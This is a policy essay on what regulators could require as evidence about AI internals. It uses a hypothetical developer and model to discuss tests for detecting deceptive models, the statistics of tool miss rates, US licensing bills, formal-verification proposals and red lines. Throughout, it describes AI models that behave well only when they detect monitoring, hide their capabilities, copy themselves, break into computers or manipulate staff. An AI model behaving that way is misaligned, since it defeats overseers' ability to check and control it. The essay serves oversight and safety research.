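Wasil and colleagues treat a lack of understanding as a risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded seals in the shuttle's boosters, which the design did not allow for, but the shuttle had come home each time. Feynman argued that these successes did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion. Similarly, if Larch did something odd but harmless in a test and Tern could not explain the behaviour, a regulator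 could conclude little from the harmless outcome.

One way to check a developer's understanding is a simulatability test, in which the developer predicts what its model will do in new situations. Tern's engineers would study Larch's internals, write down how they expect it to respond to a set of unfamiliar requests, and then run the requests. A fair test would need a comparison group who had seen only Larch's past outputs. If both groups predicted 90% of the responses correctly, studying the internals would not have improved the predictions. The test also covers only situations that examiners can create, so it cannot show how Larch would respond to a signal they cannot produce, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048.

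Another test targets deception directly. Developers would take two models that produce identical outputs on a chosen set of inputs. One has learned to follow instructions, and the other has learned to follow them only when it detects signs of monitoring. Because the outputs match, the developer has to tell the models apart by their internals alone. Wasil and colleagues suggest extending the test to perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and repeating it in many settings and for other dangerous qualities. This is their most useful idea for a regulator, because somebody knows the right answers and can score the interpretability tool before Tern uses it on Larch.

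They also describe formal arguments about internals. A developer would find a statement that, if true, is evidence that the model is safe, and then prove it. A computer can check such a proof even when it is too complicated for any person to follow. But finding the right statement is hard. A regulator might want proof that Larch honestly reports what it believes, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers had no method that could guarantee this for powerful models, and attempts to define a model's "beliefs" mathematically were not yet developed enough to use. More established work proves that small changes to an input will not change a model's output. It can show, for example, that an image classifier will still recognise a stop sign if a few pixels change, but not whether a model is deceptive.

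In 2024, Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that mechanistic interpretability had not yet produced any finding that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. This is now only partly true. Anthropic's system cards include evidence from model internals, but most of it, such as the hidden awareness of grading in Mythos 5, gives reasons for concern. Such evidence would help a regulator refuse a licence or discount a good test score.

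The experiment on Opus 4.6 comes closer to what a licence applicant needs, because suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, even incompletely, gave a rough idea of how much that awareness had distorted the tests. But none of the results described earlier includes a measurement of how often a tool misses deception that nobody planted, and the 2024 scheme depends heavily on that rate.

### A worked example

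The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1% of models like Larch are deceptive. Tern checks each new model with a tool that reads its internals, and never releases one that the tool flags. The tool misses 3% of deceptive models, and 10% of the deceptive models it misses go on to cause a catastrophe. The probability that a new model is deceptive, gets past the tool and causes a catastrophe is

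0.01 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.00003

or 3 in 100,000. This is three times the illustrative limit for loss of control, so Tern would not get a licence. Without the tool the risk would be 1 in 1,000, so the tool has made Larch much safer and Tern still fails. To reach 1 in 100,000, Tern needs a tool that misses no more than 1% of deceptive models.

Tern could measure the miss rate by trying the tool on test models that it knows to be deceptive. If the tool misses a fraction *m* of them, and the trials are independent, the probability that it catches all *n* is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on *m* by setting this probability to 5%:

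(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to 3/*n*. If the miss rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing at least one miss would have been more than 95%. The last column below shows the risk if the true miss rate equals the bound and the other two invented numbers stay the same.

| Deceptive test models, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate | Risk at that bound |
|---|---|---|
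| 5 | 45% | 45 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 14 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |

A perfect score on 100 deceptive models therefore supports an upper bound of only 3% on the miss rate, and Tern would need a perfect score on 300 to qualify. If the tool missed one, Tern would need about 470 deceptive models. Honest models do not count towards these totals. If only 20 of the 100 models in the test that Wasil and colleagues describe were deceptive, the bound would be 14%. The 80 honest models would still be needed to measure false alarms, because a tool that flagged every model would never miss a deceptive one.

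The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful. Training hundreds of frontier models from scratch would be far too expensive, so Tern would probably fine-tune many deceptive versions of a few existing models. A tool that catches one version will probably catch the others made the same way. Suppose Tern makes its 100 test models with five training methods, and the tool catches either all or none of the models made with each method. Tern then has only five independent trials, and the bound is 45%.

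It is also doubtful that the test models would resemble the real danger. Tern knows they are deceptive because it made them that way, and planted deception may look different inside a network from deception that developed during ordinary training. Tern could try to let deception arise more naturally, but then it would be less sure which test models were deceptive and could not score the tool. The same difficulty limited the probes that detected Anthropic's planted coding behaviour. A good score would also mean little if Tern later adjusted Larch until the tool no longer flagged it.

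Even a perfect set of trials would measure only one of the three numbers, the tool's miss rate. Nobody has a population of frontier models in which to count the deceptive ones, or a record of how often such models cause catastrophes. If 10% of models were deceptive, and half of those that got past the tool caused a catastrophe, the tool could miss no more than 1 in 5,000 deceptive models. Under those two guesses, which no trial can check, Tern would need about 15,000 trials without a miss, fifty times as many as before.

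### What US licensing proposals ask about internals

US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in the same year as Wasil, in a short *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* published in September 2023. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop models such as GPT-4 or systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain "risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance, and adverse incident reporting programs". A separate provision would make developers disclose essential information about a model's "training data, limitations, accuracy, and safety". None of these requirements concerns model internals, so Tern could comply without looking inside Larch.

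In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy organisation, welcomed the plan to license models like GPT-4. In April 2024 it published its own model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The overview in *Model Legislation* (2024) lists permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a new government office and emergency powers, but does not mention model internals. A year later the organisation released a successor, the Responsible AI Act, which it says establishes "critical testing requirements for advanced AI systems".

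Blumenthal had hoped to produce a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. The bill he and Hawley introduced in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, went less far on licensing but came closer to addressing model internals. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme. On request, they would have to hand over "model weights or other adjustable parameters" and "detailed information regarding the training, model architecture, or other aspects" of the system. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

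With Larch's weights, the department could study the model's internals itself, but the bill would not require Tern to explain them. If Tern took part and Larch did badly, the department would write a formal report on the risks, but Tern could still release Larch. The programme would also have to collect data on "scheming behavior", which the bill defines to include a model "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". Behavioural tests are weakest at detecting such concealment, yet the bill does not tell the department to look for it in the weights.

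The bill leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". Before then, the penalties would apply only once a model left the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the department could ask for weights only if it already knew which companies to investigate, and that a model used only internally gives no outward sign that it exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence, called the bill a great first step, but in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* it regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before training or internal use.

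The main House proposal of 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license verifiers rather than developers. Under its July text, the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to verify how well the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. Applicants would have to describe the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they planned to use. These could include interpretability tools, but the bill's licensing rules do not require them. The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes a model using "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

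Obernolte's bill also replaces a fixed limit with a comparison, under which risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test could be much easier to satisfy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Larch has a 3 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $30 million, and a widely used model could easily bring more benefit than that. Larch would exceed the limit in *Affirmative safety* but could pass under the FRONTIER Act.

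A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to Wasil's original idea. MeriTalk reports that it would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of those capabilities. As Wasil wanted, development could not proceed by default. However, the agency's safety rules could call for behavioural tests, evidence about model internals or both.

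Some proposals would make evaluation compulsory without giving the evaluator the power to block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews one such framework, which would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This would put the burden of proof back on the evaluators, because the developer could release a model even if its evaluation was slow or inconclusive.

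*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a stricter system, in which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of a potentially high-risk model. If the results were inadequate, regulators could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. Governments could enforce this by allowing only compliant developers to access advanced AI chips. Examiners might get the model's weights, but this proposal, like the others, does not require the developer to explain how the weights work. US licensing proposals have adopted the principle of requiring permission first much more readily than the idea that the evidence should include an understanding of the model.

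### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Critics of numerical limits object that nobody can estimate these probabilities. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too undeveloped for good quantitative analysis. It also found no well-established safety engineering practices for these systems. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of rare accidents because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how those failures combine. Tern has no comparable data, and if it claimed a risk of 1 in 100,000, a regulator could not tell whether the true figure was 1 in 1,000. The objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, because weighing benefits against catastrophic risk requires an estimate of that risk's probability.

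In *Declare and Justify*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a way to regulate AI without knowing these numbers. Developers would have to publish and justify every important assumption behind their safety tests, unless publication would be dangerous. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would have to stop if the experts found them inadequate or if the tests revealed unacceptable danger.

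For a finished model, Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions. The examiners must have thought of every serious way the model could cause harm. A model that fails their test tasks must also be unable to do the dangerous things those tasks represent. And the examiners must have drawn out the model's full ability. Suppose Larch fails every simulated attack on a power company because it is bad at writing the necessary code. If Larch could instead persuade an employee to reveal a password, the second assumption is false, and failing the tests is little evidence that Larch is safe.

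Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, provided examiners understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no current way to justify them for a model acting on its own, because it may find methods that no human has considered. They are also less confident than Hubinger about measuring capability, because they think it is unclear how anyone could show that examiners had found the limit of what a model can do autonomously.

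Permission to train a future model requires more assumptions. Developers commonly plan to watch for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Tern might decide to pause when a model can find simple software flaws, expecting this to happen well before any model can take down a power grid. The plan works only if the weaker skill appears first and the gap is wide enough for Tern to test the model in between. Barnett and Thiergart point out that no existing method can predict how large this gap will be, or whether there will be one.

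Their proposal deals with capability tests, but it would still improve Tern's application. Tern would have to declare that it had guessed the 1% and the 10%, that it had treated fine-tuned versions of a few models as independent trials, and that it expected natural deception to look like the planted kind. None of this is visible in the answer of 3 in 100,000. A regulator who saw the list could give a reason for rejecting the application, and Tern would know what to work on next.

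The standard of justification can depend on what is at stake. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a "Validity Case", in which a developer must substantiate its claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence allows and give others a real chance to challenge it. The assessor would decide how much evidence to require based on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and what alternatives exist. Regulators would not always need a single proven explanation of how the model works. They might accept less evidence for using Larch as a loan-screening tool that Tern can switch off than for publicly releasing Larch's weights, which Tern could never take back.

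Declaring assumptions makes a licensing system workable, but regulators still cannot measure whether a model meets a limit of 1 in 100,000. If legislators put that number into law and developers are honest about their assumptions, no frontier model will qualify. Legislators could instead let regulators decide whether the assumptions are good enough, but they would lose the precision that made a numerical limit attractive. Barnett and Thiergart would accept the stricter outcome. They would stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, and they say several of the most important assumptions cannot currently meet that standard.

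## Demands for mathematical proof of safety

Tests cover only a sample of Larch's behaviour, but a mathematical proof can cover every case. Programmers can prove, for example, that a sorting program will put any list in order, including lists nobody has tested. The licensing schemes would accept formal arguments as one kind of evidence among several, but some researchers want governments to make proof a condition of running powerful AI.

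The proofs they want come from formal verification. An engineer first writes a specification, which states in a logical language exactly what a system must or must not do. The engineer or a computer then writes a proof that the system meets the specification, in steps small enough for a simple program to check.

### Code that carries its own proof

The most ambitious plan is *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. They assume that a sufficiently capable AI, or a malicious person using one, will find and exploit any weakness in the systems around it. Passing a set of tests is little protection against such an adversary, but even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

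Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998. A programmer attaches a proof that the program will satisfy a given specification, and the recipient checks the proof, so the recipient does not have to trust the programmer. The original uses were modest, such as showing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the idea to requirements such as never inventing a bioweapon.

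Tegmark and Omohundro would also build the check into hardware. Before running an AI program for Tern, a powerful chip would check the attached proof against a safety standard, and it would not run the program if the proof failed. Unlike licensing, this would work against someone who stole Larch's weights, because the thief would not apply for a licence but would still need chips. They point out that when Meta gave academics access to a language model, its weights leaked within a week.

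The law would therefore require all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to make sure that their products run only code with a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, except that chips would enforce the rule automatically. Other equipment would make similar checks. A terrorist group that wanted to release an artificial virus might need an AI to design it, a machine to synthesise its DNA and drones to spread it, and none of these would operate without first receiving a proof of safety.

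Chips already sold do not make these checks, and someone could try to tamper with the new ones. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's cryptographic keys. They also call for global standards, because otherwise a developer could use chips from a country without the rule.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that proof is the only guaranteed route to safety. The argument rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, the paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is a good reason to worry about systems that nobody can prove safe. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the proof is short enough to find, and it does not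 help decide which property to prove.

### Why proofs are hard to find but cheap to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols. If each symbol can take two values, there are 2^*n* strings of length *n*. For *n* = 100 that is about 10^30, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking one string is easy, because the checker reads it once and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express most of mathematics.

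Good provers do not search blindly. If a prover can split a proof of length 100 into two independent parts of length 50, it has to search

2^50 + 2^50 ≈ 2 × 10^15

strings instead of 2^100. The same computer would finish in under a month. Human mathematicians split problems in this way, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to learn to do it too.

This difference between finding and checking is why an untrusted AI could supply the proof. The checker would reject any invalid proof Larch wrote, so people would have to understand and trust the short checker, but not Larch or the proof. They would also have to be sure that the specification matched what they meant, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

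### Turning a trained network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro propose using interpretability tools to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which an AI could then prove safe. They describe the inner workings of language models as "far too messy" for easy formal verification, and do not expect a model like Larch to come with a proof of its own safety. They expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks.

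For example, in one research problem they propose, researchers train a network on unsorted lists paired with sorted versions until it sorts well. They then use an interpretability tool to recover the network's sorting method as a program. A specification for sorting is easy to write, since the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Once a computer has proved that the program meets this specification for every list, the researchers can use the program and discard the network.

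Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this need not make AI less capable. Neural networks learn well because a training program can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error, which it cannot do for the lines of an ordinary program. Once training has found a good method, they see no reason conventional software should run it less efficiently.

This plan avoids one weakness of ordinary interpretability, that a simplified stand-in for Larch may lack a mechanism present in the original. If Tern deployed the stand-in itself, the proof would apply to the system people use. Mistakes in the extraction could make the stand-in less capable, but could not make it violate the specification.

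The extraction has to be nearly complete for the program to be useful, but existing methods give only partial explanations. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will automate the work. They also suggest that a model could write out its own knowledge as code, but worry that this may require human-level AI, by which time it could be too late.

### A guarantee around an unexplained network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a complete proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers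 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Russell has separately called for developers to prove that their systems comply with red lines.

An example shows why nobody has to explain the AI. Suppose a chemical company uses a neural network to control the heater on a tank whose temperature must never exceed 150°C. Once a minute, the network reads the temperature *T* and requests a heater setting *u* between 0 (off) and 1 (full power).

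Engineers who know the tank supply the world model. At setting *u*, the temperature can rise by at most 4*u* + 1 degrees during the next minute, where the extra degree allows for disturbances such as a warm delivery of raw material. If the heater is off and the cooling system is at full power, the temperature cannot rise at all. The specification is that *T* never exceeds 150. A short conventional program stands between the network and the heater, and passes on a request only if

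*T* + 4*u* + 1 ≤ 150

Otherwise the program ignores the network's request and turns on full cooling. It allows full heat at 145 degrees and at most a quarter of full heat at 148, and it always turns on cooling above 149.

The proof is short. If the temperature is at most 150 now, it will stay at or below 150 for the next minute, because the program either accepts a request that satisfies the inequality or turns on full cooling. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so a tank that starts below the limit never exceeds it.

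This proof does not mention the network, so it would still hold if the network had a hidden aim of blowing up the tank, or if the company replaced the network with a random number generator. The company does not need to know why the network requests a particular setting, and can retrain it without redoing the proof. But the proof guarantees only what the specification covers, so the network could still ruin every batch by keeping the tank too cold.

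### Which demands for proof require understanding

A law requiring this kind of proof would require developers to understand the network's surroundings instead of the network itself. The engineers need to know how the tank heats and cools, and Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to interpret and check the world model, which they expect to be easier in many cases than interpreting the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Someone who knows the rules can prove that a program never makes an illegal move, even without understanding how it chooses good ones.

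Some proofs use a network's internals without explaining them. In the stop sign example described earlier, a computer can use the image classifier's weights to calculate limits on its outputs, and so prove that it will still recognise the sign after small changes to the picture. An examiner then knows that those changes will not alter the classification, but may have no better idea of how the network recognises stop signs.

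Extracting a program from a network comes closest to an understanding requirement, since a tool has to work out the network's method and express it explicitly. But the hardware rule that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would not require extraction, because a chip would also accept a program that an AI had written from scratch, provided its proof was valid. No person would have to understand the program. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer a proof that people can read to one that only a machine can check, but consider the machine-checked proof sufficient.

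Some specifications would require developers to understand the model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. To prove this, Tern would need a reliable way to find out what Larch believes, which is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge described earlier. But a general demand for mathematical proof allows developers to avoid understanding their models, unless the law also requires that the proof concern the model's internal reasoning or that the developer explain how the model works.

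### Harms that resist specification

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that nobody can write adequate specifications and world models for the harms that matter most. He uses an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, who suggest an AI that could verify whether the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson thinks precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require a physical simulation of the virus and a human body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, an unusually simple one chosen to make the simulation possible.

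In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he had attacked an impossible version of the idea. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer could specify this by listing forbidden sequences and deciding how close a match to reject, without simulating a human body. This is a good answer for known pathogens such as smallpox, but it does not cover a new virus that is on nobody's list, which was Dickson's main concern. The harder version also appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose example covers any sequence that could be used to make substances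 harmful to health.

Larch is harder to constrain than a DNA synthesiser because it produces text. Suppose a law required proof that Larch never helps anyone make a pathogen. An answer about growing cells in a laboratory might help a student pass an exam or help a terrorist produce a virus, depending on what the reader knows and does next. Tern could substitute something easier to define, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a capable model or a determined user may find harmful answers that the list allows. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once somebody optimises for it.

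Protecting one system is much easier to specify than making an AI harmless to everything else. An engineer can state precisely that nobody should be able to log in to Tern's servers without valid credentials. Proving that code written by Larch will never damage anyone else's computer would require a model of every computer the code might reach. Specifying that Larch must not manipulate people would be harder still. A commenter on a later defence of the approach asked how anyone would write a specification against exploiting human psychology, and there is no obvious answer.

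### When the world model is wrong

A proof about the tank applies to the real tank only if the engineers' claims about heating and cooling are true. If a pipe clogs and full cooling no longer stops the temperature from rising, the tank may explode even though the proof is still valid. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the total failure risk to software.

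Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, answers this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model does not have to be exact if it errs in the safe direction. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation. The tank model, for example, only gives a limit that the temperature will not exceed, rather than predicting the temperature itself. Engineers can often state such a limit with confidence even when they do not know the exact starting conditions.

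A cautious model also rules out useful actions. If the engineers allowed for a rise of 20 degrees from disturbances instead of 1, the network could never heat the tank above 130. To be safe, a model of people's reactions to Larch might have to allow almost any reaction to any text, and then no answer would pass. One commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That judgment seems right for conversations with the public but too broad for tanks and other equipment that engineers already know how to model.

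Dickson also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme that funds much of this research, replied that the approach does not depend on this, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that allows for error in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and the proof holds whenever the model is right, then the system should meet its specification over *n* steps with a probability of at least

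(1 − *ε*)^*n*

If *ε* is 1 in a million for each minute of the tank's operation, the guarantee is about 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. Because short guarantees are much stronger, Ammann suggests renewing them as the system runs. But 365 daily guarantees are no better than a yearly one unless somebody checks the model in between. She therefore recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller that takes over if they differ. In the tank, a monitor might detect that the temperature was rising under full cooling and stop the reaction. This works if the warning comes early enough and the backup is safe. Simply switching the controller off is not always an option, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, for example in a moving car.

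The formula still needs a value for *ε*, and for Larch this would be as much a guess as the probabilities in a licence application. Ammann's best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators could then challenge them, much as Barnett and Thiergart want them to challenge the assumptions behind safety tests.

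It can also be hard to know whether a proof accurately describes a particular machine. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser with a valid proof could be sure that the machine had no manufacturing defect or hidden circuit. A chip that checks each program before running it would partly solve this problem for software, but someone would still have to inspect the chip. A person who uses Larch over the internet can't confirm any of this. Dickson expects such guarantees to require intensive and continuous physical inspections.

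### Proofs about large networks

These difficulties would remain even if computers could easily prove things about neural networks, which they can currently do only in fairly limited cases. In one common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network follows a different simple formula for each combination of on and off units. With 300 such units there are 2^300 possible combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but a model of Larch's size has vastly more units, and its specification would be much more complicated than a limit on temperature.

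Ordinary software has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The best-known success in proving software correct is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the British research programme, that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by skilled testers on real systems, including a helicopter. This is strong evidence that such proofs can have practical value, but she adds that the effort they require has historically scaled poorly with the size of the software.

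For networks that control equipment, one promising method is a neural certificate. Researchers look for a safe region that contains the system's starting state and that the controller will never let the system leave. In the tank example, this region was every temperature up to 150. A power grid has thousands of interacting variables, and its safe region may be too complicated for a person to write down, so researchers train a second network to describe it. A separate checker then verifies the description. As with ordinary proofs, the certificate is much easier to check than to find. But it does not explain the controller, and it is itself a neural network that people may not understand.

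### What changed in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro reported that the best system could prove 82.6% of a collection of Metamath theorems without human help, up from 56.5% for a system from 2020. Ammann's 2026 plan lists more recent advances, including a November 2025 *Nature* paper by Hubert and colleagues on AI that produces machine-checked proofs at mathematical olympiad level. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese model released in April 2025, learned to break a theorem into smaller goals, much as Tegmark and Omohundro had expected. They were right about the direction of automated proof, and Dickson had also accepted that AI would probably help with this part of the problem.

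AI also writes far more code than before. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. This is evidence that AI can write code, but not that it can prove code correct. Ammann is concerned that people's ability to verify software has not kept up.

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, led it when it began in 2024, and Ammann now directs it. It is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple and his colleagues hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified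 "gatekeeper", like the program that controls the heater in the tank example.

ARIA has since narrowed the programme. In November 2025 it cancelled a phase that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved that phase's £18 million to tools that help AI agents build formal models and proofs, and dropped a planned second phase of projects on physical systems. Its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million between them, meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in commercial use.

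One reason for the change, Ammann writes, is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA adds that events have disproved the original plan's assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only if developers have to use it. The programme's leaders have therefore become less hopeful about the rule that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted, even though the technology for finding proofs has improved faster than they expected.

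Better provers make ordinary software easier to prove correct and may make it practical to verify larger systems. They could also help with certificates for neural controllers, although scale remains a problem for a model like Larch. The other obstacles are mostly unchanged. An AI can suggest specifications and look for gaps in them, but people still have to decide what counts as harm, and a faster prover cannot detect that a cooling pipe has clogged. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof becomes easier. One of the unsolved problems she lists is how to show that a proof applies to the system in question.

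Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because its specifications are comparatively clear and much of what it deals with is software. One aim of ARIA's new projects is to contain AI agents. If engineers could prove that the software around Larch never lets it reach an outside computer without permission, that guarantee would hold whatever Larch's objective, subject to assumptions about the hardware. The guarantee would not cover what Larch writes to its authorized users.

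## Red lines that developers must show they will not cross

Nobody can fully specify harmless AI, but it is easier to name a few things that no AI system should ever do. A red line prohibits one of these things outright, without requiring anyone to understand how the model works. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants developers to show, before releasing a system, that it will not cross these lines. That could require them to understand how the model works.

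### Prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours

Red lines can prohibit certain uses of AI by people, or certain behaviours by the system itself, whatever its user has asked for. The EU AI Act, for example, restricts how people may use AI-based video surveillance. *AI red lines*, a 2025 World Economic Forum article to which Russell and eight others contributed, gives the example of an AI agent that spies on someone through a webcam because this helps it carry out a legitimate request. A rule about uses would not cover this case, because the user did nothing wrong.

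The two kinds of rule call for different evidence. Governments usually enforce rules about uses by punishing people who break them. A government that obeys a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has to keep people in charge of the launch, but it doesn't need to know anything about a model's weights. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. States have made less progress on weapons that choose their own targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, after a week of talks in Geneva in November 2026, states agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Advocacy groups blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. That dispute is about military advantage, and better evidence about models would probably not settle it.

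A ban on a behaviour makes the developer answer for what the model will do. Some proposals go further and ban an ability. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, lists as one possible red line a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. Under that wording, Tern would break the law by releasing a version of Larch that could copy itself, even if the model never did so.

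A ban on an ability is easier to check than a ban on a behaviour. Following Hubinger's method, Tern could fine-tune Larch to copy itself and measure how well it does. If Larch still fails, Tern has fairly good evidence that it lacks the ability. If Larch succeeds, Tern cannot release it. Under a ban on the behaviour, Tern could release a Larch that can copy itself, provided it could show that Larch won't. Behavioural tests are weakest at showing whether a model will use an ability it has.

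### Russell's demand for proof before release

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, addressed to the Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley in July 2023, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. Russell said providers in each of these industries have to show that their products meet specified safety criteria before selling them, and "If that's not possible, so be it."

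However, Russell did not think researchers could usefully define which systems pose an existential risk, the danger that worried him most, or give developers an approved design to follow, as regulators can for nuclear plants. He therefore proposed basic requirements under which regulators would withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers or defamed real people. Providers would also have to build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies, and show that it works.

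In December Russell told a Senate forum that Congress could "at minimum require proofs that systems will not exhibit certain obviously unacceptable behaviors". *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) lists revealing classified information as well as the behaviours he had named in July. A system that crossed a line would have to come off the market immediately, and its provider might pay a fine. Every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator switch it off. This last condition would be very hard to meet, because anyone who has a model's weights can rewrite the software that runs them.

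Russell told the senators that the internals of language models are "largely impossible to understand", but he did not ask Congress to make developers understand them. His rule would require a result and let developers choose the method. He also called compliance necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a system could cross none of the red lines and still do harm. He values the rule partly for the research it would force companies to do. A developer that has to prove its system will never copy itself has a strong reason to build systems whose behavior it can predict.

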